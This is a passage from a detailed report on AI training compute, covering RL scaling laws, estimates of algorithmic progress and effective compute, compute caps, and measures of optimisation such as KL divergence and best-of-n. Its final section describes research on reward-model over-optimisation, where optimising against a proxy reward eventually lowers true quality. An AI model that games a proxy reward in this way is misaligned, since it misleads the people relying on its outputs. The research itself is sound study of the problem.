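| 3x | 90% |
| 10x | 99% |

A tenfold increase in compute therefore improves performance greatly in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near the top. Pretraining loss falls by a similar proportion with each tenfold increase across a much wider range. Part of the difference arises because RL performance is measured here as the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. But ScaleRL's ceiling on its main set of problems was 61%, well below that limit.

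The researchers set aside 1,000 maths problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable early part, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. In a second test, with the larger mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Scout, they extended a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours of training out to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested that the estimate of the ceiling was accurate to within 0.02.

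These are good results, but the extrapolations cover factors of only 2 and 2.8, while a developer planning a frontier run may want to predict results at ten or a hundred times the scale of its experiments. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues saw similar trends on a separate maths competition, but they didn't try to establish how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

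The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches. Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A method that looks best in a short experiment can therefore turn out worse in a long one.

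Model size also affected the gains from RL. Scout, the larger model, passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. If this holds at the frontier, a developer whose RL gains are levelling off can raise the limit by pretraining a larger model, so RL would be another reason to scale up pretraining.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

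Two studies from 2026 examine how the best split of compute between pretraining and RL changes as the budget grows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because experiments with small models are affordable and a program can verify every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it got every move of the solution right.

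From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived this law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term means that a model with a lower pretraining loss scores higher after the same amount of RL. The second means that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, g, which is larger for models pretrained on more data.

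Shen and colleagues used the law to compare hypothetical budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. The best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% of all compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting RL early on a weak model was a poor use of compute. In actual runs with a 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best results rose from 5% to 32%.

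There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to frontier models. The largest compute budget in the exercise is less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Shen and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the part of the curve where rewards were still rising, so their law has no ceiling. They repeated the work on maths with one 1-billion-parameter language model and found that more pretraining again led to higher scores and faster gains from RL. This supports the shape of the law for language, but not the chess percentages. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle instead of one, RL helped much less and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

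With a ceiling, RL's share of compute could eventually fall again. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical study of simplified models, the best share for RL rises with the budget at first and then declines, though pretraining always takes the largest share. The chess experiments may cover only the rising part of that curve.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested longer extrapolations, but on agents trained from scratch to play two video games rather than on language models. They gave the agents Elo ratings, as used in chess, by comparing which agent did better in the same game. On budgets of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Either gap means the stronger agent wins nearly 80% of the time.

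The researchers then trained agents with 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times more. The agents scored about 80 points below the prediction in both games, close enough to be useful for planning. But in Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points to the best score at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than half of what the law implied. Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, because the researchers chose the best of several model sizes at 10¹⁸ FLOP but tried only one at 10¹⁹.

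In Craftax, a smaller model also beat a larger one at one intermediate budget, which no smooth scaling law would predict. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were learning to enter a dungeon instead of fighting enemies, and replacing one skill with another needed no extra capacity. They doubt that a single scaling law can cover every RL task. For language models, Microsoft AI (2026) reports long, steady gains from RL in training MAI-Thinking-1, as performance rose with the logarithm of compute, but the company has an interest in presenting its method favourably.

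### Does RL compute buy as much as pretraining compute?

Ord argues that extra compute for reinforcement learning (RL) improves performance far less than extra compute for inference, when the model thinks about each question. He uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show how its score on AIME, a maths competition, rises with each kind of compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times the compute.

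A later chart for o3 supports this slope. As RL compute increased by four orders of magnitude, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or about 15.5 percentage points for each factor of ten. Ord also finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, and that o3 needs about three times as many to match GPT-5. The first comparison is useful because OpenAI disclosed that o3 used over ten times as much RL compute as o1. The second is weak because Ord has to assume another tenfold increase for GPT-5.

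To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Combining the steps gives:

- 100x pretraining ≈ 1,000x inference ≈ 1,000,000x RL;
- 10x RL ≈ 2.2x pretraining.

RL compute must therefore grow by three orders of magnitude to match the gain from one order of magnitude more pretraining compute. Ord notes that this fits with how little a model learns from each RL attempt compared with predicting text.

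Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but considers the figure of 10,000 unreliable, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and each slope depends on a few points. More importantly, better methods can make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost almost nothing. If the slope has doubled since o1, then by Ord's reasoning a tenfold increase in RL would be worth a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining.

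Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rates can't apply to such tasks. His conversion from inference to pretraining is also uncertain, because one of the two estimates behind it comes from a 2021 study of AI systems that play board games.

Epoch AI's earlier claim that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining seems to contradict Ord's estimate. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain from RL. RL trained models to make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples, and he credits most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to that extra inference. In its comparison, Epoch AI credits the whole improvement to post-training. Both approaches are reasonable, but Epoch AI's leaves out the cost of the extra inference, which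 developers pay every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls by roughly 5–10x a year for a given level of performance.

The chess experiments provide a separate check on Ord's estimate of one-third. When a compute budget is split optimally between pretraining and RL, an extra operation must improve performance equally in either, because otherwise moving compute between them would help. If RL has 20–28% of the compute, raising RL compute by 1% takes 25–39% as many operations as raising pretraining compute by 1%, so it yields 25–39% as much improvement. That range includes one-third, which makes Ord's estimate more credible than the charts alone do, though the match could be a coincidence because the chess models are so different from o1. A tenfold increase in RL compute probably improves performance less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but the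 ratio of the two gains could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, or outside that range for tasks unlike maths and chess.

### Why RL's rapid growth has to slow

RL's low returns mattered little while it used very little compute. Each row of the table shows the effect of increasing RL compute tenfold while pretraining stays the same.

| RL relative to pretraining, before | After | Increase in total compute |
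|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01x |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8x |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2x |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. If RL compute started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and total training compute would only have doubled. Another year at the same pace would multiply the total by 500, whereas the training compute of frontier models has grown by 4x or 5x a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI didn't expect the faster pace to last much more than another year.

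If total compute keeps growing 5x a year after RL compute reaches parity with pretraining, a developer that freezes pretraining and gives the whole increase to RL can grow RL compute ninefold in the first year and 5.4-fold in the second. If pretraining grows as well, RL growth must slow sooner. Developers could postpone the slowdown by moving chips from experiments to the final run, but they can do that only once. They also need enough new problems and test environments for the model to practise on.

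Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a million-fold and that this had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase, which he equates with one step between GPT generations, would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's 200,000-GPU Colossus data centre with five data centres of that size. If returns are twice as high as he thinks, the same step would take a 1,000-fold increase, still far more than developers can add in a few years.

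Measured in orders of magnitude, RL has so far added little to the growth in total training compute. If RL accounted for half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, pretraining alone still used about 800 times GPT-3's compute, an increase of 2.9 orders of magnitude, and RL added another 0.3.

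## Better algorithms and the estimate of effective compute

Since GPT-3, researchers have kept finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from less than 2x a year to more than 10x. At the higher rates, better methods would have improved frontier models more since 2020 than larger training runs have.

### What a saving in compute is worth

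The compute-equivalent gain, f, is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given performance, and

effective compute = f × raw compute

If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same performance at any scale, f is 3. The same compute budget counts as three times as much compute, a gain of 0.48 OOM.

This example is close to a real one. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

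L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3's parameter and token counts. It predicts the same loss for a smaller model trained on more text with about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that frontier developers cut the compute they needed by a factor of 2 to 4 by switching to Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to training tokens.

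### Fitting the rate to past models

Most work on the subject starts from the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few bodies of text, mainly Wikipedia articles. They took the general form of the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data count for more each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × t)

D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

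Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add, and the effective compute from a fixed amount of raw compute grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year. In the fit, a and b are chosen to best explain why newer models have a lower loss than older ones with the same number of parameters and amount of data.

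"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compares about 90 versions of its scaling-law equation and tests how well each predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually quote this as 8 months, or 2.8x a year. The interval corresponds to 1.8x to 6.3x a year.

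The true uncertainty is larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x based on updated data. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the fit assumes all developers had equally good methods at any given date. In practice, those with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and the fit can't separate the effects of the two on the loss. Whitfill argues that progress could be up to nine times slower than the study found.

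Extrapolating the rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, on top of a roughly million-fold increase in raw compute. But Ho and colleagues didn't observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for such a comparison.

### Inferring the rate from benchmark scores

A model's loss on Wikipedia is a weak indicator of whether it can write software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses test scores. Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a year or two, so the paper first combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. A model rates higher if it does well on tests where other models do poorly. On this scale GPT-4 rates 1.60 and GPT-5 rates 2.65.

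They then split each model's capability into a part due to compute and a part due to its methods:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met this condition and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), so the central estimate of algorithmic progress is about 6x a year.

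This figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and progress of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They had too little data to test whether a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, so they had to assume that it does.

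### Why catching up is a different quantity

Some much higher estimates measure how quickly developers can match what others have already done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, put this progress at 16x to 60x a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI researcher Aaron Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher plotted every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through the points.

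The slope of each line shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57x. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Scher's overall guess for the next year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible and can distil a larger model into a smaller one, advantages that the leader didn't have. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, which Scher's method would count as a gain of more than 30x. But distillation doesn't help the leader in the same way. Ho points out that a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP can distil it into a copy that needs less compute, but can't use the copy to get a better model out of another 10²⁵ FLOP.

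Catch-up rates also depend on how efficient the first model was. If a developer reaches a new score by using compute wastefully, later models that match it will seem to show a large gain in efficiency. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove Scher's results. Scher excluded both and still got an average of 44x and a median of 16x, and Shah conceded the point.

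Missing models are harder to deal with. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's score first, possibly with less compute, but the database has no good compute figure for o1. Shah also thinks later models score better partly because their developers tune them for benchmarks. Even so, Shah agrees that 3x a year is too low for catching up. Scher's rates shouldn't be included in an estimate of how much has gone into frontier models since GPT-3, because that estimate concerns the leaders.

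### Which inventions saved the compute

The estimates above measure only the total effect of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, measures the effect of each invention separately.

One study began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. It took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

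| Change | What the component does | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient steps | Adjusts the step size for each parameter | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44x |
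| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The curve each processing unit applies to its input | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink the steps as training goes on | under 1.05x |

These savings don't multiply. The researchers also built a "retro" transformer with four old components at once. According to the separate results, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers suspect that the components of a modern design suit each other, so an old component does more harm there than in the old design.

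Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The modern transformer needed 7.9x less compute than an LSTM at this scale. Adding estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers brings the total saving to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains were larger for larger models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. For each type, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 for the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law:

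LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore a function of compute, f(C), and setting the two losses equal shows how it grows:

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

C is the compute the LSTM uses, and each tenfold increase in it nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9x at a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29x at a loss 2.5 above it. The retro transformer, by contrast, had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the newer components save roughly the same share of compute at any size.

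The other gain that grows with scale comes from switching to Chinchilla's split between parameters and data. Without running experiments, Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute developers would waste by following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who favoured larger models. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and the waste grows as compute increases beyond that.

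The final step was to extrapolate everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend for all notable models had reached in 2023:

- switching from LSTMs to transformers saves 352x;
- switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's saves 3.7x;
- all the other changes together save 2.6x.

The product is about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of it. According to this analysis, most of the progress that others had measured came from using two inventions at ever larger scale.

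The total of 3,360x is much less certain than the finding that gains grow with scale. None of the LSTM runs used more than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Better settings for the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent much less effort on scaling them than on transformers.

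Gundlach and colleagues say that their total falls short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000x estimate by a factor of 6.5. The real shortfall is probably larger, because their total covers eleven years and the estimate covers only nine. Growth of 2.83x a year for eleven years would give 93,000x, which is 28 times their total.

Other work supports the general finding. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gains that depend on scale may even be more common than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They gave mixture-of-experts models a constant saving of 2x, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the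 other. The two figures disagree, but both are well above 2x.

### Adding algorithms to the raw count

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 6.3 years after GPT-3. Over that time, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 6.3 × 0.477 = 3.0 orders of magnitude (OOM) at 3x a year, or 6.3 × 0.778 = 4.9 OOM at 6x a year. Astra's raw compute is about 3.4 OOM above GPT-3's on the central estimate. Adding this to the algorithmic gains gives an increase in effective compute of 6.4 to 8.3 OOM, or between 2.5 million and 200 million times.

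Taken literally, this means that matching Astra with 2020 methods would require between 8 × 10²⁹ and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At the 10²⁰ operations per second assumed for Astra's training run, its 100,000 GPUs would take between 250 and 20,000 years to do this much computation.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates, including Ho's own best guess of 10x a year (80% interval: 2x to 50x), which covers both pretraining and post-training.

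| Source of the rate | Growth per year | OOM from algorithms in 6.3 years | With 3.4 OOM of raw compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 2.0 | 5.4 | 37% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | 2.8 | 6.2 | 45% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 4.9 | 8.3 | 59% |
| Ho's best guess | 10x | 6.3 | 9.7 | 65% |

The choice of rate changes the total by more than four orders of magnitude (OOM). Raw compute is much less uncertain. Under the assumptions considered earlier, Astra's could be 2.9 to 3.9 OOM above GPT-3's, a range of one OOM. Two of the rates also rest on data that ends in 2023, so applying them to 2026 is an extrapolation.

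### Why the sum can mislead

Adding the figures for compute growth and algorithmic progress treats them as separate contributions. But if a method's benefit grows with scale, part of the algorithmic gain exists only because developers also bought more chips. Forethought shows how much this could matter, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which ran to 2025 and put the total efficiency gain at 21,400x. With compute rising as it did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155x, mostly from the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months.

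The result also depends on what the new methods are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers, assuming that the saving from mixture-of-experts is the same at every scale.

The largest gain in the analysis, 352x, came from the transformer, which GPT-3 already used in 2020. The 2.1x rate in the table includes that gain, so it doesn't simply carry over to the years since GPT-3.

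Even the gain from Chinchilla's split depends on what it is compared with. At GPT-3's compute, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives an 11-fold saving over Kaplan's rule. But that form of the rule would have produced a model of about 510 billion parameters. Compared with the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI actually trained, the saving is threefold.

The list of known improvements since GPT-3 is short. The Chinchilla split reduces the compute needed by 3x, the newer transformer components by 1.33x and mixture-of-experts by at least 2x. Multiplying these gives about 8x, or 0.9 OOM, well short of the 3 to 5 OOM in the sum. If mixture-of-experts saves 20x at the frontier, the product rises to 80x, or 1.9 OOM. Some of the rest could come from methods that companies keep secret. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against a slowdown, since they credit the transformer with only 7x and found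 no sign that progress slowed after it appeared.

Better training data probably explains much of the difference. The fits by Ho and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of better algorithms, because either one lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the gain, but that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and a new optimiser called Muon.

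Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague tested the claim in September 2026 for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text came from pages chosen by a separate model trained to pick out those that improve results.

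Patel's team found that text and design contributed almost independently to the test scores. Multiplying their separate compute savings of 12.0x and 3.7x gives 44x, but changing both at once improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. At that rate, better methods and data would have added 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-3 and Astra.

The true gain at the frontier may be larger. The models in the experiment were tiny, and Patel's team point out that many inventions make very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in a small run. The experiment also left out synthetic data. On the other hand, careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages too. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it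 is best not to filter at all.

Post-training makes a single multiplier even harder to defend, because its gains differ by task. Ho lists an estimate that individual post-training techniques are usually worth a 5x to 30x increase in compute, but they may not reduce loss on ordinary text. If the old method levels off below the new method's score, no amount of compute closes the gap, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. A figure for effective compute since GPT-3 therefore needs to be given for a specific task.

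### The case for a rough common scale

Researchers who use effective compute know about most of these problems. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and declines to defend any exact rate, but still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because quite different approaches all point to it. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei can see what his company has achieved, but he gave only a guess of about 4x a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

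Ho's most direct example compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing both with other GPT models gives progress of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the output of a larger model, in which case some of this progress is a small model catching up with a larger one.

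Leaving algorithms out of a forecast amounts to assuming that they won't improve, and the evidence against that is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, takes its starting rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year from research on image recognition, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78. Over ten years at a constant rate, that interval comes to between 2.4 and 7.8 orders of magnitude. A forecast can include the full range to show readers how much the result depends on it.

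Rules that limit training compute depend on the same numbers. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, developers under the cap could match today's 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP models in five years. Forethought argues that the cap would stay effective for longer if most algorithmic gains need large runs. But matching existing models is catch-up progress, and if the compute needed for that falls 20x a year, as Scher guesses, it would take less than two years.

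The first version of Anthropic's safety rules, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a new model used twice the raw compute of the last one tested, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 would mean that effective compute had tripled and no test was due, while a gain of 3 would mean that it had risen sixfold and a test was required.

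A developer can estimate the gain from a new algorithm far better than outsiders can, by training small models with both the old and the new method. But if the gain grows with scale, estimates from small models will be too low, and tests triggered by growth in effective compute could come too late. Anthropic's policy also required tests at regular intervals, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools that might not show up in effective compute.

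## Measuring how strongly training changes a model

Compute is a poor guide to how much training changes a model, so some researchers measure the change directly by comparing the model's outputs before and after training. Others measure how much information the training signal contains. None of these measures has a fixed relationship to compute.

### Optimisation as selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best. If p is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, then

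optimisation power = log₂(1/p) bits

An outcome scores about 20 bits if only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, and about 40 bits if only one in a trillion is. Each extra bit halves that proportion.

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in one of every 1,000 attempts before training and in every attempt afterwards. By this measure, training supplied about 10 bits on that problem. The result depends heavily on the starting point. A 300-token answer with only one acceptable wording would score almost 4,700 bits if the starting point were tokens drawn at random from GPT-3's vocabulary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, therefore includes in its set-up a default distribution, which describes what would happen without any action.

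Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. A process that needs a million random guesses to find a one-in-a-million answer scores the same as one that finds it immediately. One reader distinguished power, which an observer can see in the result, from effort or pressure, which depends on the search method and the resources each step uses. In those terms, compute measures effort. Dividing the bits by the time taken doesn't solve the problem. Richard Kennaway noted in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost that a desk calculator would then become more intelligent just by running faster.

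### KL divergence

KL divergence, the usual measure of how far RL moves a model, has this formula:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives output y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

KL divergence and Yudkowsky's measure agree when training removes a model's wrong answers and leaves the relative frequencies of the right ones unchanged. The KL divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the share of answers that were right before training. If p was one in 1,000, this is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that ln(1/p) is the smallest KL divergence that can make the model right every time. A real training run can also change the style or length of answers, which adds to the KL divergence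 without making more answers right.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. If a model chooses between two answers with equal probability before training and picks the correct one 99% of the time afterwards, KL(after ‖ before) is 0.64 nats, but KL(before ‖ after) is 1.61 nats. Most of the studies below use the first order.

### Choosing the best of n answers

The relation between compute and KL divergence is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring procedure picks the best. The model's weights don't change, but its final answers come from a different distribution. Imagine ranking all possible answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n falls at position u with density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

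KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table shows this for different values of n. The average gain is in standard deviations and assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution. The last column, n/(n + 1), is the highest rate at which the chosen answer can beat a single answer from the original model.

| Answers (n) | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Average gain in reward | Maximum win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
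| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 99.99% |

Going from 10 answers to 1,000 takes 100 times the compute, but raises the KL divergence only from 1.4 to 5.9 nats and roughly doubles the gain in reward. Optimisation can therefore grow much less than compute.

Pretraining moves a model much further than choosing the best of many answers does. If pretraining lowers the loss from 10.8 nats per token, the value for an untrained model, to 3, and the model predicts its own text about as well as real text, then it has moved 7.8 nats per token, or about 2,300 nats over a 300-token answer. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds at most 5.9 nats.

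Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n sampling makes the model always give the good output, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's result grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate if every individual answer is improbable and n isn't too large. These conditions are plausible for long texts but not for multiple-choice questions.

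The limit on KL divergence depends strongly on the order in which the two models are compared. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the limit for KL(before ‖ after) as n − 1 − ln n, which is 6.7 nats for 10 answers and 992 for 1,000. This 100-fold increase in answers raises the limit about 150-fold, compared with about fourfold for KL(after ‖ before).

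### Over-optimising a proxy reward

More selection improves the answers only if the score is a good guide to quality. The score often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model's errors matter more as optimisation continues. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

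Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment on this effect for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised GPT-3-style models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or RL, and scored the results with the gold model.

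The proxy's score kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true reward R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve made a real advance prediction. The researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The RL curve probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

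The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this happens at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. For RL, the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1, and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

RL appears to tolerate more optimisation than best-of-n on this scale, but less when measured by compute. Suppose best-of-n reaches its peak at 100 answers. Reaching four times the KL divergence would then take about 5 million answers, or 50,000 times as many. In RL, each step builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing held it back. Distance d therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and a run 2.7 times as long as the one needed to reach the peak would lose everything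 it had gained. This assumes that the fitted curves hold that far, which is uncertain.

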